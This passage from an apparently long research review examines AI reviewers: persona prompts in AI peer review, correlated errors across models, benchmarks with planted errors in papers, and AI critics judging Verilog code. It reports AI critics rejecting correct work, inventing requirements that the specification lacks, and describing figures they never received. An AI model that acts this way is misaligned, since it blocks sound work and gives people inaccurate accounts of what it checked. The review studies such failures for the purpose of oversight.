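| Permissive | 46.8% | 0.01 |
| Majority vote of all personas | 75.1% | 0.50 |
| Metareviewer that reads all personas' reviews | 81.8% | 0.60 |
| Average human reviewer | 83.9% | 0.68 |

The human figure has an unfair advantage, because the conference based its decisions on the human reviews.

None of the specialist personas in the table did much better than the default reviewer, and the empiricist did worse. The critic and the permissive reviewer were useless as judges, since their figures imply that the critic rejected nearly every paper and the permissive reviewer accepted nearly every one.

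The critic persona partly tests the prediction that sceptical instructions should change detection more than an expert title does, but also cause more false alarms. Scepticism had the larger effect on verdicts. But a critic that rejects everything might still list real flaws that others miss, and nobody counted those flaws.

Sahu and colleagues had another model compare pairs of reviews for depth, clarity, balance and usefulness, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The empiricist scored 1,558, the default reviewer 1,136 and the average human reviewer 540. With that gap between the first two, the model should prefer the empiricist's review to the default reviewer's about 92 times in 100, even though the empiricist's verdicts were less accurate. A persona can evidently make a review look much better to a model without improving its conclusion.

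When Sahu and colleagues added ICLR's official guidelines to the prompt, the theorist persona's verdicts improved, but those of the empiricist and pedagogical reviewer personas got worse.

### What combining the personas added

A majority vote matched 75.1% of decisions, about three percentage points more than the theorist alone. The metareviewer, a model that reads the other reviews and writes a final one, matched 81.8%. This is the best evidence in *ReviewerToo* for using a panel, but it isn't clear that the gain comes from the variety of personas.

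The metareviewer checked the reviewers' claims against the paper and a summary of related research, discarded unsupported ones and weighed the rest by importance. Those steps might have helped just as much if every review had come from the default persona, but the results include no panel of repeated default reviews for comparison.

More reviews didn't always help, either. The metareviewer matched 74.8% of decisions with the three best personas, but only 61.2% when Sahu and colleagues added what they call the base reviewers.

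One of their examples lets us compare the flaws that different personas reported. The paper was about hiding watermarks in images with a very small neural network. The empiricist recommended accepting it, and the theorist and the pedagogical reviewer recommended rejecting it, as the conference did. This looks like a real difference of opinion, but the empiricist listed seven weaknesses and the theorist raised five of them too:

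- The results don't show how much performance varies between runs.
- The cost of the extra training is unknown.
- The method depends on careful manual tuning.
- There is no theoretical guarantee that it works.
- The presentation is untidy.

Only the empiricist complained that the paper tested too few kinds of attack and did not have people judge the images. The theorist praised the range of attacks but said that the main idea resembled earlier work and that the comparisons left out some recent methods. The personas raised some different points, but most of their disagreement was about how much the same weaknesses mattered.

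The empiricist and the pedagogical reviewer also both complained about stray line numbers in the text, and the pedagogical reviewer said that figures were missing. These seem to be false alarms, probably caused by the system converting each manuscript to plain text before the models read it. Giving reviewers different personas can't protect a panel from a fault in the copy they all read.

*MARS* (2025) provides a fairer test of variety. In its system, one model answers a question, several others review the answer, and a metareviewer combines their comments. The researchers compared ordinary reviewers with reviewers given contrasting personas, such as conservative and aggressive. The personas improved results only on MMLU, and only marginally. The researchers suggest that the randomness of ordinary runs already supplied some variety and that the personas added little. Aggressive reviewers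 also criticised correct answers, which sometimes led the metareviewer to change them.

These reviewers checked answers to questions, not whole papers, and differences in aggression are the least likely to reveal new flaws. Still, the result is consistent with the prediction that a panel gains nothing from personas that differ only in tone.

### How alike AI reviews are

Even without assigned personas, human reviewers differ from each other more than AI reviewers do. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They used a model to turn each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, and then calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings. Boudreau and colleagues used the same measure for subject keywords. Identical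 reviews would score 1.

For 60 papers, they generated new reviews with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared them with the human ones:

| Reviews compared | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Different reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Reviews of different papers (GPT-5.1) | 0.470 | 0.646 |
| Reviews of different papers (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.470 | 0.553 |

Two reviews of the same paper are bound to be similar because they discuss the same work, so the score has limited room to rise. The increase from 0.811 to 0.882 covers more than a third of the distance between typical human reviews and identical ones. The difference was larger when the team compared only the weaknesses and questions, so similar summaries of the paper don't explain it.

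The similarity between reviews of different papers is more worrying, because it suggests that the models recycle their criticisms. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

All these AI reviews used a prompt that called the model "the best reviewer in the world" and said it kept incredibly high standards. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 gave papers an average of 7.3 out of 10 and Claude gave 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. Baumann and colleagues didn't test a version without the praise, so its effect is unknown, but the models were less strict than ordinary human reviewers even with it.

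AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores, so the models shared preferences that people didn't. Some of those preferences were superficial, since papers that a model rewrote without adding any experiments scored an average of 0.45 points higher across the GPT and Claude reviewers.

Similar wording doesn't prove that reviewers found the same flaws. Two reviews could use the same stock phrase about different problems, or describe the same problem in different words. Using a single prompt also made the AI reviews more alike than they needed to be.

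A detector labelled 15,899 of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Their average similarity across papers was 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews, a far smaller gap than in the experiment. The people who submitted them presumably used many different models and prompts, which may have made the reviews less alike. However, the detector makes mistakes, and the other group included reviews written with some help from AI. The comparison also doesn't show whether different prompts or different models had the larger effect.

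### Whether different models make different errors

If copies of one model miss the same flaws, one remedy is to use models from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options.

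Models from the same company shared more errors, but on these questions the difference was only about two percentage points after adjusting for accuracy. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A user who builds a panel from different companies' best models may therefore get less variety than expected. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges' errors stayed correlated when the researchers switched to each company's higher-tier model.

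Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what such correlations do to a panel. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth

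k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than about 2.6.

On this task and two similar ones, simulated panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. That comparison favours people, because the answer key was their own majority view, but it is consistent with Baumann and colleagues' finding that human reviewers are more varied.

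Using models from different companies again helped only slightly. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither Kohli nor Kim's team compared these figures with those for repeated runs of a single model, which presumably share even more errors.

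Rewording the prompt left the panel's value almost unchanged, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9 votes. So a shared procedure can make models' errors more alike. Kohli suggests that personas, a more radical change, might alter the correlations, but didn't test them.

These results are discouraging for majority votes, but someone looking for flaws doesn't need a majority. On 949 of the 1,000 pairs, at least one of the nine judges was right, while the best single judge was right on 718. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar gap with 15 models. The best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly and a majority vote 84.3%, but on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

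Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses, and a user taking an exam can't tell which model to believe. A reviewer's claim is often easier to check. If one model out of nine reports that the abstract gives 140 galaxies and the table lists 14, the user can compare the two. If misses correlated at 0.39, as the errors did in Kohli's panel, two models that each catch 30% of a paper's flaws would still catch about 43% together. Only experiments with planted errors can establish whether misses in real reviews are this correlated.

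### The best case for persona panels

The same reasoning is the best argument for persona panels. A persona that occasionally reports a flaw no other reviewer does can be useful even if it is no better a judge than the default reviewer. The empiricist and the theorist each made some points about the watermarking paper that the other missed, and a panel would have given the author both sets.

Personas are more likely to have this effect if they also lead reviewers to different evidence. In *InnoEval* (2026), a system for judging research ideas, each persona has a background, goals, reviewing habits and a level of knowledge in several areas. The system hides some search results from each persona based on that knowledge, so the reviewers see different material. The researchers found that adding personas consistently improved the evaluations. This is the most favourable result for persona panels,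 but the improvement might come from the different evidence or from having more reviewers. The result also doesn't show that the panel missed fewer errors in finished papers.

A panel can also lose the benefit of having varied reviewers when it combines their reviews. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a council of five personas, including a cost analyst, an ethics assessor and a methodological sceptic. The members rank each other's reviews, and a chair then gives less weight to comments that seem anomalous. This protects applicants from one persona's exaggerated objections, but it could lead the chair to discount a serious flaw that only the cost analyst noticed.

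A panel could instead give more weight to reviewers with a good record. In *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a conference in which an AI area chair rated reviews by six personas. When the chair could see each persona's past ratings, the accuracy of its decisions rose from 55% to 67%. But the panel included a "skimmer" and a "bluffer", so part of the benefit came from learning to discount reviewers nobody would choose to include. The "expert" earned the highest ratings, but its description asked for careful assessments and full engagement with the paper, so it prescribed effort more than it assigned a credential. When the personas could see their own ratings and adapt, they mostly changed their tone, confidence and choice of points, without consistently improving the substance.

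Researchers have shown that different personas change the tone, emphasis and scores of AI reviews, but they have not yet shown that personas make reviewers less likely to miss the same flaws. The evidence for using different models is somewhat better because their errors overlap only partly, though nine models are equivalent to far fewer than nine independent reviewers. A user who still wants personas should give each one something different to check or read, because changing only the persona's title leaves every copy of the model with the same paper and the same tendencies.

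## How many planted errors AI reviewers catch

The experiments on conference papers had no list of the papers' known flaws, so they couldn't show how many the AI reviews missed. Other teams have planted errors in papers and given the papers to AI reviewers, much as the BMJ did with human reviewers.

### A referee's role or a list of checks

The experiment that put 140 dwarf galaxies into an abstract is the most useful one for judging personas. Zubeldia and colleagues used 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all posted after the models' training data ended, and planted 357 errors of four types:

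| Type | Subtle example | Blatant example |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | A value quoted slightly wrong from the cited paper | The cited paper's conclusion reversed |
| Numbers | A second decimal that differs between abstract and body | 140 galaxies instead of 14 |
| Mathematics | The wrong sign on a minor term | A formula that adds a mass to a plain number |
| General issues | A typo | An abstract that contradicts the body |

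There was also a middle level of severity. Each paper came in one clean copy, for measuring false alarms, and three flawed copies, nearly all of which had four errors. Three models from different companies judged whether a review had identified each planted error. For one paper, a member of the team made the same judgements without seeing the models' and agreed with them on 127 of 132. In the other five, the models counted an error as identified when the human judge thought the review had missed it.

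The team tested three models with the one-sentence request for a referee report and with the 978-line instructions. They also wrote a 471-word prompt that names the four types of error and briefly illustrates each, with little about how to look for them. This table gives the detection rates, with the share of flags on clean copies that turned out to be false in parentheses:

| Model and field | Referee prompt | 471-word prompt | Full instructions |
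|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, astrophysics | 11.9% (7.0%) | 20.9% (27.3%) | 37.3% (5.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, astrophysics | 36.7% (1.0%) | 52.5% (19.3%) | 53.3% (5.2%) |
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 60.5% (8.7%) | 68.9% (17.1%) | 61.3% (3.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, machine learning | 11.1% (3.5%) | 48.9% (21.4%) | 51.1% (22.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, machine learning | 43.9% (5.9%) | 65.9% (10.9%) | 72.2% (11.5%) |
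| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 63.9% (9.2%) | 76.1% (21.4%) | 81.1% (13.0%) |

The choice of model mattered most. The referee prompt gave all three models the same role, but GPT-5.5 caught at least five times as many errors as Gemini.

The full instructions raised detection in all six comparisons, although GPT-5.5's gain of 0.8 points on astrophysics could easily be chance. The three models' average detection rate rose from 36% to 51% on astrophysics and from 40% to 68% on machine learning. These results support the prediction that a prompt with specific checks should raise detection more than one that only assigns an expert role, and they come from the most direct test of it so far.

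However, the experiment compares a role with a procedure and has no condition without a role. "As if you were a journal referee" is a bare role prompt. Models given a neutral request, such as "List the errors in this paper", might have caught fewer errors, the same number or more. The role might have led models to catch fewer errors, because referees' reports usually contain a summary, some praise and an opinion about the paper's importance, which leave less room for errors. On the clean copies, models with the referee prompt raised almost no objections to the mathematics or the numbers.

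The structured prompts also had an advantage because both name the types of error that Zubeldia and colleagues planted. The team left out missing controls and inadequate experiments because these are hard to score objectively. A user whose paper lacks a control group should therefore expect a smaller gain from the prompts.

### The cost in false alarms

The 471-word prompt produced most of the gain in detection, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from telling a model what to check. On astrophysics papers, it also caused many more false alarms, mostly about mathematics. Between 17% and 27% of the models' flags were false, compared with 1% to 9% under the referee prompt. The full instructions lowered that share to between 3% and 6%, but on machine learning papers they were not reliably better than the 471-word prompt.

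These percentages are the share of flags that were false, whereas a false-positive rate is usually the share of sound statements that were flagged. They can therefore rise even when a reviewer raises fewer false flags. On machine learning papers, the full instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9, but they also reduced its total flags from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

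The prediction was that specific checks would somewhat increase the number of false alarms, as COBPeer did among novice reviewers. The number rose with the 471-word prompt on astrophysics, but not with the full instructions.

### What code and retrieved papers added

Claude Code is an agent, a system that lets a model work in several steps, run programs and fetch documents. Zubeldia and colleagues ran it with the same Claude model and prompts to measure what the tools added. With the full instructions, the tools raised detection of numerical errors in astrophysics papers from 79.1% to 91.1%, and of mathematical errors from 55.0% to 71.4%. The tools made no significant difference on machine learning papers, which contain fewer equations and numbers to check.

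With the referee prompt, the agent caught fewer errors than the plain model, 28.8% instead of 36.7% on astrophysics and 34.4% instead of 43.9% on machine learning. The tools may not have helped because a referee's role apparently doesn't lead a model to recompute anything. In the astrophysics runs, the agent read each paper and replied without writing any multi-line scripts, although it could have, whereas it wrote 21 when given the full instructions.

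Even with detailed instructions, the agent didn't use every tool. It could have downloaded the papers that a manuscript cited, but it never did. Skepthical, a reviewing system that the team built, requires this step. It picks out important claims that rely on a citation, downloads the cited papers and asks a model whether they support the claims. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics papers, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. The journals that emailed reviewers a checklist also had trouble getting them to follow steps that nothing enforced.

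On machine learning papers, compulsory retrieval gave no advantage. Skepthical, which used it, caught 53.3% of the citation errors, while Claude and GPT-5.5 each caught 57.8% from memory. One reason is that more of the planted errors could be recognised without opening the cited paper, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong source (14 of 45, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics). The team calculated that this explains only about a quarter of the models' improvement from astrophysics to machine learning. The rest probably comes from the models' better knowledge of the machine learning literature, which fits the idea that subject knowledge helps a reviewer recognise a problem.

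Overall, Skepthical caught 70.6% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt caught 68.9% and 76.1%, so Skepthical's extra machinery barely changed total detection. Its main benefit was fewer false alarms, which made up 2.8% and 4.0% of Skepthical's flags, compared with 17.1% and 21.4% of GPT-5.5's. That comparison may favour Skepthical, because the team used Skepthical's mathematics module to decide which mathematical complaints were false.

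### One extra sentence

A much shorter instruction can also help. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and had two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review them. With an ordinary review prompt, the models caught 12.1% of the errors. A one-sentence instruction to cross-check the paper, for example by comparing numbers in the abstract with the results, raised this to 22.2%. Alharbi didn't try the instruction on clean papers, so its effect on false alarms is unknown.

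Liu and Shah got a similar result in an early experiment. They put one error into each of 13 computer science papers, and models found 7 of them, according to *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). GPT-4 struggled when asked just to review the papers but did better when asked specifically to find errors.

Supplying the papers' figures made Alharbi's models worse at finding errors, even though some errors were mismatches between the text and a figure. The odds of detection were about 1.5 times as high when the models saw only the text. The models also gave the papers higher scores when they saw the figures. Half the text-only reviews described figures the models had never received, so a detailed comment isn't proof that the reviewer looked at what it describes.

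Alharbi also changed who had supposedly written the papers. Some copies named highly ranked institutions, others gave invented institutions with modest names, and the rest had no names. The names did not significantly change how many errors the models caught, and average scores differed by less than 0.1 points on a ten-point scale.

These models may be less biased than human reviewers, who were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors when they could see the names. But the models' scores left little room for bias to show, because both models, working from the text alone, gave every group of papers an average between 7.0 and 7.2. That includes a group of rejected papers that human reviewers scored at 3.4. The experiment also concerns the author's identity, whereas a persona changes the reviewer's.

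### Systems that play roles

AgentReview simulates a whole conference, with models playing reviewers, authors and area chairs. The reviewers have traits such as "knowledgeable" or "unknowledgeable". If role-playing improved error detection, this system should be good at it.

Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) compared ProReviewer with six other systems on 115 papers, each with one planted logical error. A system got credit only if it mentioned the error among the paper's weaknesses.

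| System | Approach | Model size (parameters) | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | Keeps a log of claims and open questions | 8 billion | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | Reviewer from an automated research system | 397 billion | 21% |
| TreeReview | Breaks the review into a tree of questions | 397 billion | 19% |
| ReviewRL | Trained like ProReviewer, but without the log | 8 billion | 17% |
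| AgentReview | Simulates people with different roles | 397 billion | 15% |
| DeepReview | Trained on conference papers and reviews | 8 billion | 5% |
| CycleReviewer | Trained on conference papers and reviews | 8 billion | 2% |

AgentReview did slightly worse than the other two systems that used the same large model, but the differences are about five to seven papers and could be due to chance. The systems also differ in many other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of the roles, but it gives no sign that simulated people find more errors.

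ProReviewer did best with a far smaller model. As it reads, it logs each claim as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified, and uses the log to decide which section to read next. For example, it can check a claim in the introduction that a method works "across domains" against the experiments and find that they cover only one domain. Every criticism in the final review must cite a log entry. ReviewRL had the same base model, training stages and reward functions, so this procedure probably accounts for most of the ten-point gap between them.

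ProReviewer also noted some errors in its log but left them out of its final review. Greenhalgh said that human reviewers do this too. A user who wants a full list of errors should therefore ask for the reviewer's notes as well as its report.

The two systems at the bottom of the table learned from conference reviews without ProReviewer's method of investigation. OpenReviewer, another small model, was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews and found under 2% of the errors in Zubeldia's experiment. This training goes further than a persona because the model learns directly from what referees write. The results suggest that a model can learn to sound like a referee without learning to find errors. They are weaker evidence about large models, which may find errors well even while imitating a referee.

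In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) compared their own AI review system with AgentReview and two others on 1,164 contradictions planted in 257 papers. Their system outlines the paper, reads it in detail and then writes a review. It caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. Part of the advantage came from the model, since their system used Claude and the others used GPT models. When the team ran one of the other systems on the same Claude model, it caught considerably more contradictions, but their own system still did much better.

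### Why the rates differ so much

In these experiments, AI reviewers caught from about 1% to 81% of planted errors. Differences between models account for some of this range, but the same model can also get very different results. In two of the experiments, GPT-5 was asked directly for errors, so it had no human reviewers' habits to imitate.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 713 flawed copies of machine learning papers, each with one planted error. Each error invalidates a key claim, and the team filtered out trivial or superficial edits. Five models ranked the passages they considered most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 did best, including the planted error among its top ten passages 39.1% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst at 19.8%.

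*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, then used it again to check each reported mistake and discard false alarms. This checker found 60% of 90 errors that the team had planted in five of their own papers. The errors ranged from wrong calculations and formula typos to flawed mathematics that only a specialist would recognise.

The difficulty of the errors probably explains much of the gap between 39% and 60%. When Litvak planted errors in psychology papers, the first set was so easy that the models soon caught almost everything. He made the test harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes, and in the final version the systems caught between 30 and 71 of 100 errors. Severity labels can be a poor guide to how hard an error is to catch. In Zubeldia's experiment, models caught the "subtle" general issues more often than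 those at the middle level, because a typo is easier to notice than a results section that doesn't match the methods.

A reviewer also catches more planted errors when it may list more passages, but the reader then has more to check. In FLAWS, GPT-5 had the planted error among its top three passages only 19.2% of the time, half the rate for its top ten. Over 100 papers, listing ten passages per paper would catch about 39 planted errors and give the reader 1,000 passages to check, while listing three would catch about 19 and give the reader 300. Some of the other passages may contain real errors.

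These differences make it risky to compare an AI reviewer's detection rate with the quarter to a third of serious flaws that journal reviewers reported. The strongest models catch a much larger share of the errors planted for them, but those errors include typos and mismatched decimals, which the BMJ wouldn't have counted as major.

### Which reviewers miss different errors

In Litvak's tests, the best system found 71 errors, but all the systems together found 93, which is encouraging for panels. Running the same model three times uncovered no additional errors, which suggests that a panel made of one model would probably add little unless the personas change what it checks. Litvak didn't try personas or settings that make a model's answers more random.

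The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. One remedy to test is a checklist that lists such statements by name, as COBPeer did with harms.

Different procedures can also make reviewers miss different errors. Skepthical and Claude Code with full instructions worked from the same instructions, but Skepthical enforced its steps. On numerical and citation errors in astrophysics papers, the correlation between the errors they caught was only about 0.04. If their misses were independent, the two together would catch about 61% of the citation errors (1 − 0.533 × 0.733), compared with 47% for Skepthical alone. This supports the prediction that a panel helps when its members check different things. The two systems also used partly different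 models, so the difference in procedure may not fully explain the low correlation.

### Whether planted errors stand for real ones

A planted error gives researchers a clear answer, but reviewers also have to judge whether the methods suit the question and whether a problem matters. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, using 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms by human reviewers and three AI reviewers on whether each was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

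| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards. GPT-5.2 could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people could make as many as they liked. This limit may have raised its average, since someone who lists 30 points will probably include minor ones.

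The scientists praised AI reviewers for catching mismatches between sections, checking statistics, and reading the authors' code, which human reviewers rarely have time to do. Planted errors test these abilities well. Zubeldia's instructions call for much the same patient checking.

The most common complaint was that the AI reviewers often lacked knowledge of a field's norms, which planted errors hardly test. GPT-5.2's review criticized a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to repeat its analysis. The expert replied that CERN, the laboratory behind the work, keeps those details internal and doesn't expect authors to publish them. The review had described the paper correctly, but the criticism was useless. A "particle physicist" persona might help here if it led the model to apply the field's conventions, though Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

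AI reviewers also criticised authors for leaving out things that were in the paper. Claude complained that a study of air pollution hadn't corrected for a known bias, although the authors had described the correction and given its equation. An experiment that counts only planted errors would miss this false alarm, which is one reason clean copies are important.

The panel results were less encouraging than Litvak's. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by different AI reviewers, about 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% for human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together raised 46% of the points that a human reviewer had made. Models may choose similar points when they can make only five, even if they catch different planted errors when they can list everything they find.

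Real mistakes may also be harder to find than planted ones. Teo and colleagues tested their systems on papers that authors had withdrawn because of an error. Their own system matched the authors' stated reason in 26% of cases by a lenient standard and 16% by a strict one, compared with 18% and 6% for AgentReview. All the systems did worse on these papers than on the planted contradictions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the planted errors were in AI papers. Some withdrawal notes were also too vague to match.

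Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 mistakes that their GPT-5 system had flagged in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263 (83%). So the skills that catch planted errors also catch real ones, at least when the errors are objective. Over half of the mistakes the system flagged in a larger set of 2,500 papers were mathematical. A benchmark with equal numbers of each type of error, like Zubeldia's, can therefore misrepresent how many errors a reviewer would catch in practice.

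### The missing persona experiment

None of these experiments changes only the persona and counts how many planted errors the reviewer finds. Three searches of arXiv, the preprint server where most of this research appears, found no such experiment, but one may exist in the medical literature, which the searches didn't cover. Ji and colleagues compared answers with and without a role, as did *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, but both measured qualities such as depth and clarity instead of errors found.

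The nearest result comes from software testing. In *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM* (2026), AI agents tested apps by using them as a person would. Agents with personas triggered between 29 and 38 crash bugs, while an agent without one triggered 22. This is the most favourable evidence for personas in any search for faults, but the personas also included testing strategies, such as working through an app in order and clicking the main buttons first. Those strategies lead an agent to different bugs whatever expert title it is given. The results fit the prediction that a persona helps to the extent that it leads a model to make checks it would otherwise skip.

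The central prediction, that an expert persona without instructions adds few detected errors, has not been tested on planted errors. Neither have the predictions about prestige and about telling a reviewer to be sceptical, since Alharbi used the extra sentence to tell the models what to compare, not how suspicious to be.

The test would be simple to run, because Zubeldia and colleagues have released their planted errors and scoring programs. Researchers could ask the same model to "list the errors in this paper" under four conditions: with no role, as a journal referee, as a world-class astrophysicist and, for comparison, as a farmer. They would then count the planted errors it found and its false alarms in each condition.

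They would need more errors than the original 357. If a model catches about half of them and each prompt is run once, the difference between two prompts has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If experts catch 30% of errors and novices 20%, the earlier calculation gives a persona a gain of only four points, which would be too small to detect. A set the size of Teo's, with 1,164 errors, would reduce the margin to about four points, and repeated runs on the same papers could reduce it further.

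## AI critics checking code and other AI outputs

Much of AI oversight consists of checking code, answers and agents' actions. Nearly every paper has some real weakness, so a peer reviewer who looks for faults will usually find one. But most of what a good model produces is fine, and a critic that objects to it anyway wastes people's time.

### Twelve models reviewing hardware code

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured how often models make this mistake with Verilog, a language engineers use to describe the circuits on a chip. The benchmark contains 114 pairs of short Verilog modules. The modules in each pair have the same specification, but only one passes its tests in simulation. Models made 97 of the bugs while trying to write the code, and engineers wrote the other 17 by hand. Twelve models reviewed one module at a time, without running it, and gave a verdict followed by a short reason.

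The last two columns show what happened when they had to reason before giving the verdict:

| Model | Bugs missed | Correct modules rejected | Bugs missed, reason first | Correct modules rejected, reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 3.5% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 3.5% | 15.8% |
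| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% | 14.0% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 8.8% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% | 28.9% |

When the twelve models gave their verdict first, they missed 59 bugs and rejected correct modules 325 times. All of them except Llama missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. Measuring only detection would therefore have shown almost no difference between GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5, even though GPT-4.1 rejected more than half of the correct modules.

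The models rejected correct code because they misapplied Verilog's rules, invented requirements that weren't in the specification, or objected to legal features of the language. None of the prompts assigned an expert persona, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of one. Every prompt warned the model not to assume that code with valid syntax works, which may have caused some of the rejections.

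A critic that rejects nearly everything will sometimes be right by luck. Mahmud had other models check the reasons given for 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts, and 94% of the reasons identified the real defect. Llama called 74% of the faulty modules buggy but gave a correct reason for only 41%. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module that reset itself at the wrong time, but blamed valid code and never mentioned the reset.

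The benchmark also adds to the evidence that real errors are harder to find than planted ones. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a real bug and an artificial one, made by changing a single operation in correct code. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 attempts and the artificial one in 9 of 504.

### When one output in a hundred is flawed

Half of the modules in the benchmark are faulty. The share may be far smaller in everyday use, which would make false alarms much more important.

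Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are flawed, and a critic catches 95% of the flawed ones but also flags 20% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, the critic flags 95 of the 100 flawed ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 95 of its 2,075 flags are correct, or about 1 in 22. If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, finding one real flaw takes more than three and a half hours on average.

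In general, if a share b of the outputs is flawed, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

If a harsher persona made the critic catch 98% of the flawed outputs but flag 40% of the sound ones, it would find three more flaws and raise 1,980 more false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 41 would be right. Even if the persona raised detection to 100% without adding any false alarms, 1 alarm in 21 would be right, hardly better than without the persona. About 1 alarm in 7 would be right with a milder critic that caught 80% of the flaws and flagged 5% of the sound outputs, but it would miss 20 flaws instead of the original critic's five.

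These figures for the harsher persona are invented, but Sahu and colleagues' "critic" persona, which rejected nearly every conference paper, suggests the effect could be even larger. If the rates in Mahmud's experiment held when 1% of modules were faulty, about 1 in 3 of Claude Haiku 5.5's alarms would be right. For GPT-4.1 it would be about 1 in 60, so a user would have little reason to make it more suspicious.

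### Reasoning before the verdict

When GPT-4.1 reasoned before judging, it missed 10 bugs instead of 2 but wrongly rejected far fewer modules. It became less inclined to reject modules, but it also got better at telling faulty ones from correct ones, with its Youden's index rising from 0.39 to 0.72. Gemma improved without missing more bugs, while Llama mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. The strongest models had little room to improve.

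The new prompt put the reason before the verdict and added an instruction to trace the signals, operations and timing step by step. Mahmud tested each change separately on the three models that had gained most. Changing only the order raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points. Adding only the tracing instruction, with the verdict still first, lowered accuracy by about 1 point, although the answers became about three times as long. Both changes together raised accuracy by 13 points.

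When a model writes its verdict ("correct" or "buggy") first, the rest of its answer apparently either justifies that verdict or reveals the mistake too late. In 15 answers, the reasoning ended by contradicting the verdict. For example, one of Gemma's answers began by approving a circuit, but its analysis of the logic ended with "the implementation is buggy". *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a similar experience with a model that rated code quality. Rewriting the model's scoring rules stopped helping after a while, and the only reliable gain came from fixing the order of its output.

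Peer review research predicted that specific checks would help reviewers catch more flaws but also raise somewhat more false alarms. In this experiment, the checks had the opposite effect on weaker models, which raised fewer false alarms and in some cases missed more bugs. The prediction was based on human reviewers, who overlook most flaws, whereas these models already flagged too much. A structured prompt can still help such a model, but only if the checks come before the verdict.

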